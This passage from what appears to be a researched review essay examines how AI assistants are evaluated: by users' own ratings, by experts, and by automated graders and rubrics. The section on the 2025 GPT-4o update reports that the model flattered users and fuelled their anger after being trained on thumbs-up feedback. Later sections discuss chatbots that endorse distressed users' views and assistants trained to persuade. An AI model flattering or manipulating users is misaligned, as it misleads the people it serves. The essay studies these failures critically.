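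The direction of cause is also unclear. A parent who already intends to buy will probably talk more freely about what the family wants, which makes the consultant look good at finding this out. For pacing, the association became stronger when the researchers adjusted for conversation length. But if the transcripts continued up to the payment, signs of the sale may have led the grader to judge the pacing more generously.

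In an earlier pilot of 14 conversations, some with human consultants and some with the platform's AI agent, higher rubric scores went with fewer sales. The researchers had taken the human conversations from completed sales but had chosen the AI ones for how engaged the customer was, and none of the AI conversations led to a sale. The pattern came mostly from comparing two kinds of consultant, and it disappeared in the larger sample of human conversations.

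### What a purchase says about the customer

A purchase has some advantages over a rating. The customer decides personally, paying several hundred yuan takes more commitment than choosing a number of stars, and nobody else has to imagine what the customer felt.

But a sale is primarily the company's goal. A consultant can make one by answering a parent's questions honestly or by playing on their anxiety about an unmarried child, and the payment record is the same either way. A parent who learns that the service is unsuitable and leaves may have had a more useful conversation than one who pays and regrets it. The child who is looking for a partner also isn't part of the conversation.

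Sales are rare too. Only 319 of the 59,316 conversations that the researchers sampled from had a verified payment. If a sale is the only standard, all the other conversations count equally as failures, whether the parent was grateful or furious. Renewals, refund requests and, eventually, whether the child met someone would be better measures of whether customers got what they wanted. A developer who set rubric weights by sales alone and trained an assistant on the resulting scores would be training it to persuade.

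### When a rubric helps

*RubricBench* and the legal study both used rubrics that people with relevant expertise had written for each request, but the rubrics worked well in *RubricBench* and badly in the legal study. The most likely reason is the kind of difference between the answers. Many of the pairs in *RubricBench* contained an impressive answer that broke a requirement, such as using technical language to explain something to a grandparent, which a yes-or-no criterion catches. The legal answers mostly did what the task required and differed in depth, which is harder to turn into a checklist.

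A rubric is also easier to write when the request states its own requirements. On the pairs in *RubricBench* that tested whether an answer followed instructions, Gemini 3 Flash matched 74% of the labels with its own rubric and 86% with the annotators' rubric. On general chat, the figures were 54% and 82%. Models could turn "list three reasons" into a criterion, but often missed requirements that a sensible person would take for granted. When the request leaves requirements unstated, someone who knows what the user needs has to supply the criteria. General-purpose criteria may not be enough. That would fit a result in *UXBench*, where graders using rubrics from existing benchmarks found fewer bad answers than graders giving a simple verdict.

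Fitting the weights to people's judgements can also help, provided that the weights are tested on different data. Seven weights fitted freely to 60 sales would produce a correlation of about 0.34 on average even if the scores were unrelated to sales. The evidence is better when researchers test the weights on people whose judgements weren't used to fit them. The study of answers that draw on stored memories did this, and found that fitted weights helped far more than adding criteria to a grader's instructions. Fitting the weights requires first-party judgements, so a rubric can reduce the number of users a developer has to ask but can't replace them.

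## Where the user's own rating is a doubtful standard

The comparisons so far have mostly treated the user's rating as correct and counted any gap against the outside rater or automated grader, but the user is sometimes mistaken. A rating is a poor measure of preference if an advertisement raised the user's expectations, or if the user had no real opinion and picked a number because the form required one. A user may also sincerely like an answer because it flatters them or because they can't see an error in it. Their rating then measures preference well but is a poor guide to whether the answer helped.

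### Expectations set before the conversation

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* tested whether a model's reputation changes how people rate it. In the study, 162 people in the United States each used one language model for three tasks: recreating a target picture, writing an outreach message for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases from sets of initials. Beforehand, they read a page giving the model's name, its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity.

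The page often described a different model from the one the participant would use. The researchers used three GPT models and three Claude models, ranked from weakest to strongest within each family, and paired every model with every description in its family. Someone about to use GPT-3.5, for example, might read that they would be using GPT-5. Of the three groups of 54 people, one read about a stronger model than the one they used, one about a weaker model and one about the same model. Participants rated the model before and after the tasks. The table shows the average ratings they gave before using it.

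| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. The gap narrowed after the tasks but didn't close. The paper's main text gives no effect size for the remaining gap.

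The remaining gap is more striking than it looks, because the oversold group gave higher ratings even though its models were worse on average. Nobody could undersell the weakest model in the family or oversell the strongest, so two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest and two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest.

The quality of the finished work depended on the model actually used. Each step up in model strength raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the model's description, such as from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.39, so a moderate effect on quality is still possible. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores, about the same as the raters' scores did with each other. The evidence that ratings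 depended on the description is therefore stronger than the evidence that quality didn't.

The change in each person's rating during the session was almost unrelated to the quality of their work, but fairly strongly related to whether they said the model had met their expectations (about 0.5 on a standardised scale). Some of that link is unsurprising, since both measures record the same person's opinion of the same model.

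The descriptions also changed the conversations. On the task with initials, people in the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, and the phrases they submitted were about twice as close to the model's wording. People in the undersold group wrote longer messages and collaborated more. Two people could therefore have had different experiences of the same model, and their ratings may partly reflect this.

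The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' claim that the votes behind public rankings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the models. Participants rated one named model as a whole, whereas Arena's voters choose between two anonymous answers. Expectations are a more serious problem for star ratings and satisfaction surveys that compare well-known assistants with obscure ones. They matter less in A/B tests where users don't know which version they have, because both groups start with the same expectations of the product.

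### Ratings that the same person would not repeat

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the ratings this method relies on don't express a settled preference. The paper draws on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that many give different answers when asked again months later.

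The PRISM dataset contains ratings that people gave to chatbots' replies in their own conversations. One person greeted a chatbot three times, received the same offer of help each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another person rated the same neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair rated by a single person, about 20% had scores at least 15 points apart.

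These two examples probably have different explanations. A greeting gives people almost nothing to judge, so the scores may be close to random. A neutral reply to a controversial question can seem balanced or evasive, and the rating may depend on which impression the person forms first. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard ratings like the greeting's, but keep ratings like the neutral reply's and interpret them with caution.

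In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 (harmless) to 100. They hadn't written the requests, so they were outside raters rather than users. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. Annotators' scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

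Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the least consistent annotators, which changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that, about 6.6 points.

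Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency, because removing inconsistent people would leave the average about the same if inconsistency were only random noise. But the rating scale could also explain the change in the average. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can easily differ by 15 points. In that case, filtering by consistency would remove people with moderate views along with careless ones. The analysis also doesn't show that the changed labels are better, and the researchers say they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

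The most useful part of the proposal for users' ratings is to ask some people the same question twice, as the study of answers that draw on stored memories did. Surveys can also offer "no opinion" as an answer, so that a person with no view of a greeting doesn't have to invent a score.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked at first

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too eager to please, and it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

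OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

- Its offline tests, which use stored questions, generally gave good results.
- In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and patterns of use.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

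The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

User feedback may also have helped cause the problem, because the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Meta's chatbot changed in a similar way when the company trained it to win heart reactions.

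OpenAI's account of the episode doesn't clearly show that experts were right and users were wrong, though it is often read that way. The expert testers were mainly worried about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. The offline tests, which didn't depend on users' reactions, also missed it because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed.

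Users also helped to reveal the problem. OpenAI monitored their feedback and early use, and within two days of the release it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may give a thumbs-up because they enjoy being told that their business plan is brilliant, then find the praise worthless when every plan receives it. If that happened here, the mistake was to treat an immediate reaction as the user's whole opinion, and asking the same people again a week or a month later might have corrected it.

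### Agreement that readers overlook

Agreeable answers could do particular harm in emotional support. *What Users Cannot See* measured nine behaviours in replies to people in distress. The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

A statistical analysis sorted the nine behaviours into three groups:

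- *Soothing* covers validating feelings, calming the person down and affirming their worth.
- *Reframing* covers offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction and gently challenging a moral judgement.
- *Endorsing* covers agreeing with the person's view of what caused the problem, agreeing with their moral judgement of others, and intensifying the emotion.

The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the default version, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. If someone writes that a colleague ignored them out of spite, a friend-style reply might agree that the colleague is cruel, while an equally warm therapist-style reply might ask whether there could be another reason.

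Two clinically trained annotators then rated 60 of the replies. Ninety-four lay adults rated those 60 and 30 others, with about three people rating each reply. Two automated graders, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, applied the same scheme. The table shows agreement as a weighted kappa, and the share of behaviours that both experts marked as present and most lay raters also noticed.

| Behaviour | Expert with expert | Lay average with expert average | Automated graders with expert average | Noticed by lay raters |
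|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.67–0.72 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.65–0.71 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.63–0.65 | 60% |

Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both experts had marked. They missed replies that took the writer's side about what had happened or who was to blame, or that heightened the emotion. The researchers call this a blind spot in preference-based evaluations.

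The evidence that lay raters are especially likely to miss endorsing is modest. With 30 instances, the share they notice could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, a range that includes the 67% for reframing. Endorsing may simply be hard to identify, for experts as well as lay raters. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.40, and the lay average matched the expert average about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On soothing and reframing, where the experts agreed much more, lay raters fell further behind them.

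Lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. They may still have noticed the differences, since someone can see that a reply takes the writer's side and consider that helpful. The friend and therapist versions also differed in endorsing by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so even raters who disliked endorsing might have given them similar scores.

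The study also didn't test users' own judgement, because the lay raters hadn't written the posts. The people who had might have been even less likely to object to a reply that confirmed their view, but they would also have known whether the colleague really was spiteful. The study didn't measure what happened to anyone afterwards either. The researchers suggest that endorsing someone's view could keep them angry or distressed, but they also say it can be appropriate, for instance when the person has been treated unfairly. An expert reading one post often can't tell whether endorsing the writer's view is appropriate.

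### Physicians and the original labels

Medicine is a clearer case of expert knowledge, because an answer can be pleasant to read and factually wrong. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,034 health questions, each with two answers and a label for the preferred one. Some labels are votes by Arena users on their own questions, and others come from HelpSteer3, where annotators judged answers to other people's questions. Three physicians then made their own choice between the two answers to each question.

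The physicians matched the original label only 60% to 64% of the time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to systematic differences between what clinicians and lay people prefer.

But physicians also disagreed with each other. All three made the same choice for 55.2% of the questions, and two of the three did for the rest, so two physicians picked at random would agree 0.552 + 0.448 / 3 = 70% of the time. A physician disagreed with the original label in 36% to 40% of cases and with another physician in about 30%. Physicians therefore disagreed with each other at least three quarters as often as they disagreed with the label.

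The remaining gap of six to ten points is real but has several possible causes. Users may have missed medical errors, or wanted something the physicians didn't value, such as a short answer or a reassuring tone. They may also have voted carelessly, or known something about their condition that they hadn't typed. Lyu and colleagues don't report separate match rates for users' votes and annotators' choices, so their figures don't measure how often physicians disagree with the people who asked the questions.

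Comparing the physicians' reasons with the users' would help show when the users were mistaken. If the physicians rejected an answer because it recommended a dangerous dose, the user's vote for it was probably a mistake. But users have at least as much authority as physicians to judge whether an answer's language is too informal.

Lyu and colleagues then trained models with rubrics that physicians had corrected. One small model's score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. Physicians also wrote HealthBench's criteria, so this shows progress by physicians' standards. The model's score on difficult general requests also rose, from 15.0 to 39.7, on Arena-Hard-v2, a test in which an automated grader stands in for ordinary judges of open-ended answers. Training towards physicians' preferences therefore didn't obviously make the answers less appealing, although no users took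 part in either test.

### Medical consultations judged from both sides

Users and experts can also agree. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, Google's system for medical consultations. Actors trained to play patients consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat in 159 scenarios, without knowing which was which. The actors then rated each consultation, and specialist physicians rated it separately. Like other role-playing participants, the actors are users only in a limited sense.

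AMIE received significantly better ratings than the physicians on 25 of the actors' 26 measures and 30 of the specialists' 32. The exception among the actors' measures was acknowledging mistakes, which applied to only 46 scenarios. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly on whether the advice to seek more urgent care was appropriate or whether the consultation was free of invented information. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than the physicians'.

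This agreement is about AMIE and the physicians overall, not single consultations. A halo effect may inflate the number of measures on which AMIE did better. Both sets of raters may also have favored AMIE because it wrote more and because the physicians, as Tu and colleagues point out, weren't used to consulting by text chat.

Physicians may have seemed less courteous in the earlier study partly because they were typing. In a later study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), patient-actors gave a video version of AMIE and physicians on video nearly identical ratings for politeness, listening and putting the patient at ease. AMIE still scored higher for assessing the patient's condition, at 0.91 against 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. AMIE had also changed between the two studies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of video.

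*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults discussed their symptoms with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment, and the analysis covers the 98 who then saw a clinician. The patients rated the conversations straight afterwards. Later, three physicians per case rated them from the transcripts, partly on the same criteria, such as how well AMIE had managed the patient's concerns.

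Both groups gave mostly favourable ratings, but the physicians' were higher than the patients'. The physicians could see that AMIE had asked about a concern and answered it politely, while the patients also knew whether it was the concern that worried them most. Patients gave more neutral ratings on AMIE's honesty and trustworthiness and on whether it would keep their information confidential, and a transcript gives little evidence about either.

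The difference is probably not due to patients disliking the technology. They had volunteered, they were paid between 25 and 50 dollars, and a supervising physician had spoken to them and cleared up any errors before they answered. If anything, this should have made their ratings more favourable. However, the physicians' score for each case was the median of three ratings, which removes unusually low ones, so the gap may partly reflect how Brodeur and colleagues combined the scores.

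### Preference and benefit

An evaluation can measure which answer the user prefers or which answer serves the user better. Much of the confusion over "human preference" comes from using one set of ratings to measure both.

When the aim is to measure the user's preference, an expert has no authority to overrule the user. A physician who chooses the other answer is expressing their own preference. The user's rating can still be inaccurate, but the remedy is to ask in a better way, such as by hiding the model's name, allowing "no opinion", repeating the question, or asking again after the user has had time to use the answer.

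When the aim is to measure benefit, the user's rating is only part of the evidence. A patient can say whether they felt heard, but usually can't tell whether the diagnosis is right. In the Boston study, three physicians reviewed each patient's medical records eight weeks after the appointment to establish the final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and at the top in 56%. Neither patients nor physicians reading the transcripts could have provided those figures on the day of the appointment. However, no test confirmed the diagnosis for about half of the patients, so even this standard rests partly on the judgement of the clinician who saw them.

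How good a grader looks can depend on the standard used. An automated grader that exactly reproduced the choices of one *ClinAlign* physician would match the original labels 60% to 64% of the time, not much better than guessing between two answers. It would match another physician about 70% of the time, as often as a doctor does. A developer should reject it for predicting which answers people would choose, but might reasonably use it to check for medical errors.

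Experts also need to know what a person is trying to achieve before they can say what would benefit that person. A tenant may like a message that gives the wrong notice period. A housing lawyer who points out the error is right, but might also want the message to set out all the tenant's rights, which could be bad advice just before her lease comes up for renewal.

One way to tell an error from a difference in priorities is to show the tenant the lawyer's objections and ask her to choose again. If she changes her mind about the notice period, her first rating was based on a false belief. If she still wants the short message after reading all of her rights, she and the lawyer want different things from it, and her preference should stand because she is the one who has to deal with the landlord.

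## Experiments that tell the rater or grader more about the user

If outsiders misjudge conversations because they lack what the user knows, such as that the tenant's lease is about to come up for renewal, giving them some of that information should bring their scores closer to the user's. Researchers have tried giving them the user's next message, the user's complaints, a description of the user and a rubric written for one person. This often changed the scores, but the experiments mostly compared the new scores with those of other outsiders rather than with the user's.

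### The user's next message

Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Turing*, tested whether raters judge a reply differently after reading what the user said next. They took 30 replies from each of four collections, two of requests for bus or restaurant information and two of general conversation. Four raters scored the user's satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, first after seeing only the conversation up to that reply, then again after also seeing the user's next message.

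The two scores were equal in 46.3% of cases. The score without the next message was higher in 35.0% and lower in 18.6%, so raters who did not have the next message overrated replies about twice as often as they underrated them.

The second score is still a rater's guess, though the paper treats it as the user's own view. In one example, the Let's Go bus service asked a caller where they were leaving from, and the caller said "eight". The service replied with an example of how to phrase a request, which the raters scored 2. The caller then gave a street name, and the score rose to 5. The caller may have been satisfied or just patiently answering a system that hadn't understood. The raters were the paper's four authors, who knew what they hoped to find.

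Agreement among the raters rose in all four collections when they saw the next message. Kappa went from 0.36 to 0.62 for the bus calls and from 0.17 to 0.35 for one of the collections of general conversation. Some increase is expected, because four people who read the same complaint will probably all lower their scores. That makes their scores more consistent whether or not they understood how much the problem bothered the user.

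Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, tested the same idea with 84 crowd workers and GPT-3.5. They used 100 replies from conversations about film recommendations. Three workers scored each reply from 0 to 100 on four qualities, either with or without seeing the user's next message. Two experts separately rated how satisfied the user was. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without the next message and the second is with it.

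| Quality | Workers' median score | Workers' correlation with experts | GPT-3.5's correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 → 65 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.52 |
| Usefulness | 70 → 56 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| Interest | 37 → 50 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.27 → 0.21 |
| Quality of explanation | 25 → 22 | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.54 → 0.50 |

Seeing the user's next message changed workers' usefulness scores more than their other scores. A film can fit a request and still be useless to someone who replies that they have already seen it. Workers scored usefulness much as they scored relevance until they were shown the next message, which brought their usefulness scores closer to the experts' satisfaction ratings. GPT-3.5's scores moved further from the experts' on all four qualities when the message was included.

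The improvement for workers is uncertain. With 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.66 runs from about 0.53 to 0.76, which includes the earlier 0.55. The instructions also told workers to rely on the next message when judging usefulness, so some of the change shows only that they followed instructions. Other workers ignored the user and relied on online reviews, explaining, for example, that many people seemed to like the film. The experts were outsiders too, so a higher correlation with their ratings doesn't establish a closer match with the user.

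When workers saw the next message, their agreement fell on three of the four qualities, including relevance, where kappa dropped from 0.70 to 0.57. Siro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the next message improves agreement when a request is ambiguous. Within each condition, they split the replies at the median into a more disputed half and a less disputed half. Depending on the quality, 18 to 25 replies moved from the more disputed half to the less disputed half when the next message was included.

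This doesn't support their conclusion. Both conditions were split at the median, so about as many replies must have moved in the opposite direction. If disagreement in the two conditions were unrelated, about 25 of the 100 replies would have moved each way by chance. The team also read individual replies and found that a next message could clarify a vague request or help a worker who didn't know the film, which is more persuasive evidence.

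### Turning complaints into a checklist

A next message helps a rater judge the answer that prompted it, but a developer also needs to judge new answers that no user has seen. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, turned users' complaints into criteria that a grader can apply to new answers. They started with 148,715 conversations between users and ChatGPT, and GPT-4 did most of the work:

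1. GPT-4 read each user message and looked for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision or a complaint about missing detail.
2. Where it found such a sign, it summarised what the user seemed to want, for example concise and direct answers.
3. The researchers cut the conversation off just before the answer that had caused the complaint. A model then wrote a new answer to the same message, with the summary among its instructions.
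4. GPT-4 compared two answers, using the summary as a checklist.

About 9% of the conversations contained a sign of dissatisfaction and 4% a sign of satisfaction. GPT-4's labels had a kappa of 0.50 with human experts' labels for dissatisfaction and 0.69 for satisfaction, so this first step, labeling, introduces many errors.

Shi and colleagues tested the checklist on 500 pairs of answers. In each pair, only one answer was written to follow the summary of the user's wishes. Without the checklist, GPT-4 often favoured the answer that ignored those wishes. With the checklist, when GPT-4 had also written the answer meant to follow them, it chose that answer more than 70% of the time, compared with about half the time when a smaller model had written it.

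This shows that the checklist changes a grader's verdict in the intended direction, but not that the user would have agreed, because the same summary guided both the writing and the grading. If a user wrote "too long" and GPT-4 summarised this as a wish for bullet points, the new answer would use bullet points and the grader would score it higher for them, but the user might be no happier.

Human experts agreed with 57.14% of GPT-4's comparisons and with one another 63.27% of the time, so even with a user's wishes written down, people often disagreed about which answer met them better. The percentages equal 28/49 and 31/49, so the sample may have been as small as 49 comparisons, in which case each figure could be off by about 14 points.

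The researchers also built a test set of 540 requests for comparing trained models. They grouped similar requests and kept those whose stated preferences were most typical of each group, because they wanted to train for what most users want. That aim is reasonable for a general assistant, but the selection removes the unusual preferences that an outsider is least likely to guess.

### Corrections that a grader doesn't notice

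In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 often overlooked what the user had asked for unless it had the checklist. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found a similar problem with newer models. Liu and colleagues had earlier concluded that users' feedback did little to improve answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that the feedback did help but the graders missed the improvement.

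The researchers first created errors whose corrections they could check. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into a strong model's answer to each of 500 difficult requests, many about programming or mathematics, and write a simulated complaint that explained the fix. In one example, a database command that should have deleted only inactive accounts deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised the faulty answers, once with the complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

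Gemini 3.1 Pro first judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, given the complaint. In a separate task, it saw only the request and the two revisions, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The last column of the table covers cases where, in the first task, it judged that only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem.

| Problems and reviser | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Grader chose the only fixed version |
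|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

For inserted errors, giving the reviser the complaint raised the share of problems fixed by 9 to 32 percentage points. (Elsewhere the paper reports a larger gain for Qwen3-8B, 35 points, from 42.7% to 77.9%.) Even a complaint that said only that something was wrong raised the share by 3 to 10 points. Yet across all of Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of inserted errors, the grader preferred the version made without the complaint in 37.8% of cases and the version made with it in 27.2%. For real complaints, the grader preferred the versions made without the complaint for both revisers.

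The grader could recognise the errors when nothing else had changed, choosing the original answer over the same answer with an inserted error at least 96% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways. Without a complaint to direct them, the models changed tone, length and formatting more, and the grader seems to have rewarded those changes.

The errors in the last column were also unusually hard to find, since the reviser had missed them without the complaint. As a grader, Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected version 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with the complaint. So a grader tends to need help with the same problems as a model revising answers.

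The results for real complaints are much less certain. Human annotators and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed well on whether revisions had fixed inserted errors (kappa 0.81), but much less on whether they had resolved real complaints (kappa 0.24, on 63 cases). Some of the supposedly fixed answers were probably not fixed, so the grader may have been right to reject them. The last column also counts ties as failures, so the 54.6% figure understates performance.

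The study is the clearest evidence in this section that a grader can reach a different verdict when it knows what the user complained about, because the same model did both tasks. But the tasks also differed, and checking for one known fault is easier than choosing the better of two long answers. Giving the complaint to the grader that chose between revisions would show how much of the difference comes from knowing the complaint.

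The researchers also left out complaints that applied to only one person. If someone asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan, a model removed the example, since other people asking for pasta wouldn't want that change. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints. The results therefore apply to problems that most people would accept as faults once they knew about them. They provide little evidence about private preferences, where an outsider has the most to learn from the user.

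### A description of the user

Many people choose a model by "vibe-testing", or trying it on their own tasks and seeing how it feels. For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers. They found that 82% had done this, and 86% had found that a model felt different from what its test scores suggested. The researchers then tried to automate vibe-testing for programming tasks.

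They wrote four descriptions of imaginary users. One is a beginner, a student who needs "very clear and well-explained" code. Another is an advanced developer who wants efficient solutions with little guidance. A language model rewrote each programming task as each user might have asked it. Automated graders received the description of the user and chose between two models' answers on qualities such as clarity and how well the answer suited the user's work. If only one answer passed the programming tests, it won automatically. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model.

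| Imaginary user | Original task | Neutral rewording | Task rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The first column shows how strongly a description of the user can affect a grader. The tasks were the same for all four users, but GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. It tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. Ignoring whether the code worked barely changed the results, so the graders responded mainly to how well the style fitted the description.

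Rewriting the tasks gave the assistants the same information. Once the beginner's request asked for an explanation, GPT-5.1 could provide one. A grader that knows about an unstated wish will penalise an assistant for failing to guess it. A real beginner might have asked for an explanation, or might have wanted only working code that day. A test should therefore use the user's original message, and the grader's extra information should describe what the user wanted from that conversation.

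Six graduate students judged a sample of 32 comparisons from the imaginary users' point of view. On the 24 comparisons with original tasks, they agreed with the automated graders 89% of the time (kappa 0.78). The sample was probably easier to judge than average, because it consisted of shorter answers on which at least two graders had agreed. Agreement was lower on the eight comparisons with rewritten tasks, where changing one verdict moves the result by more than 12 points. Itzhak and colleagues call those results inconclusive.

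This gap in the human check matters because the rewritten tasks produced the study's main finding. A larger sample would help, but it would still measure agreement about imaginary people. The graduate students and the graders both read that the beginner wants clear explanations, so both could pick the answer that explained more. No real beginners took part, and they might have found that answer patronising.

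### Applying a personal rubric and knowing the person

A personal rubric is more specific than a description, because it lists what one user wants from an answer to one question. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used such rubrics to test reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. The questions and rubrics came from the LaMP-QA dataset, and each rubric had about five items.

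Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one meant to cover everything in the rubric and one meant to avoid it. Five annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they met the user's needs. Depending on the subject, the answers that followed the rubric averaged 4.84 to 4.93, and those that avoided it averaged 1.44 to 1.49.

An automated grader that also had the rubric favoured the same answer as the annotators in 97.5% of pairs, or 99.7% when ties are excluded. Ma and colleagues use this result to justify using the grader in further tests, and it does show that the grader applies the rubrics consistently with people. But the task was easy, because the researchers had made one answer follow the list and the other avoid it. In *WildFeedback*, where the criteria came from real complaints and the answers differed less clearly, people and GPT-4 agreed only 57% of the time.

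The 97.5% agreement doesn't show that the rubrics describe the users. If the researchers had accidentally given every question the rubric of another person who had asked something similar, Gemini would have written one answer to fit the wrong rubric and one to avoid it. The annotators and the grader would have read the same wrong rubric and chosen the same answer, and their agreement could have been just as high.

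How often the grader would match the user depends on how often the rubric does. Suppose the rubric favours the answer that the user would choose in a share *p* of pairs, that there are no ties, and that the grader departs from the rubric at random in 2.5% of them. The grader then matches the user in this share of pairs:

0.975*p* + 0.025(1 − *p*)

The grader matches the user about 93% of the time if *p* is 0.95, 69% if *p* is 0.70, and about 55% if *p* is 0.55. Applying the rubric perfectly would add at most two or three percentage points. Almost all of the uncertainty is in *p*, which the study doesn't measure because no user chose between the answers.

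There is some evidence that the rubrics are sensible. LaMP-QA reports that people who checked them rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average. But a rubric can look reasonable to an outsider and still miss what the user cared about.

The study also shows that it is hard to infer a personal rubric from a user's history. Without the rubric or any information about the user, the best reward model picked the rubric-following answer 72% to 76% of the time. This may partly reflect general quality, since the answers that avoided the rubric also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Adding ten of the user's past posts made the models less accurate. The researchers then trained another model to predict the rubric from those posts. With the predicted rubric, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often exceeded their original accuracy.

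Past posts may contain the relevant fact among many irrelevant ones, and a reward model trained only on questions and answers has had little training in finding it. A short statement of what the user wants is easier to use. But a model that predicts this statement from old posts still has to infer what the user wants this time.

Ma and colleagues also claim, on weak evidence, that their test predicts which reward models will produce better personalised answers. They ranked six reward models by their results on the test and again by the scores of the answers each model helped to produce. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was only 0.26 with one method and 0.37 with another. With six models, it would need to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The grader that scored the answers used the same rubrics as the test, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that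 users preferred the answers from higher-ranked models.

### What happens when the user is the standard

The studies with better standards suggest that only some kinds of information about the user help. The short user profiles in *UXBench Pro* helped graders mainly on pairs of answers that differed in style. The stored memories in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made a reward model favour personalised answers but did not make it match participants' choices any better. A fact about the user therefore seems to help when it is relevant to the difference between the two answers, and can mislead a grader that treats every fact as relevant.

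The user's own assessment of specific qualities has stronger support, since it greatly improved predictions of satisfaction in *LLM-RUBRIC*. But asking for that assessment comes close to asking for the user's overall judgment. A developer who can get such answers can also use them to choose a grader or to train one on users' choices. Both have worked better than just adding facts to a grader's instructions.

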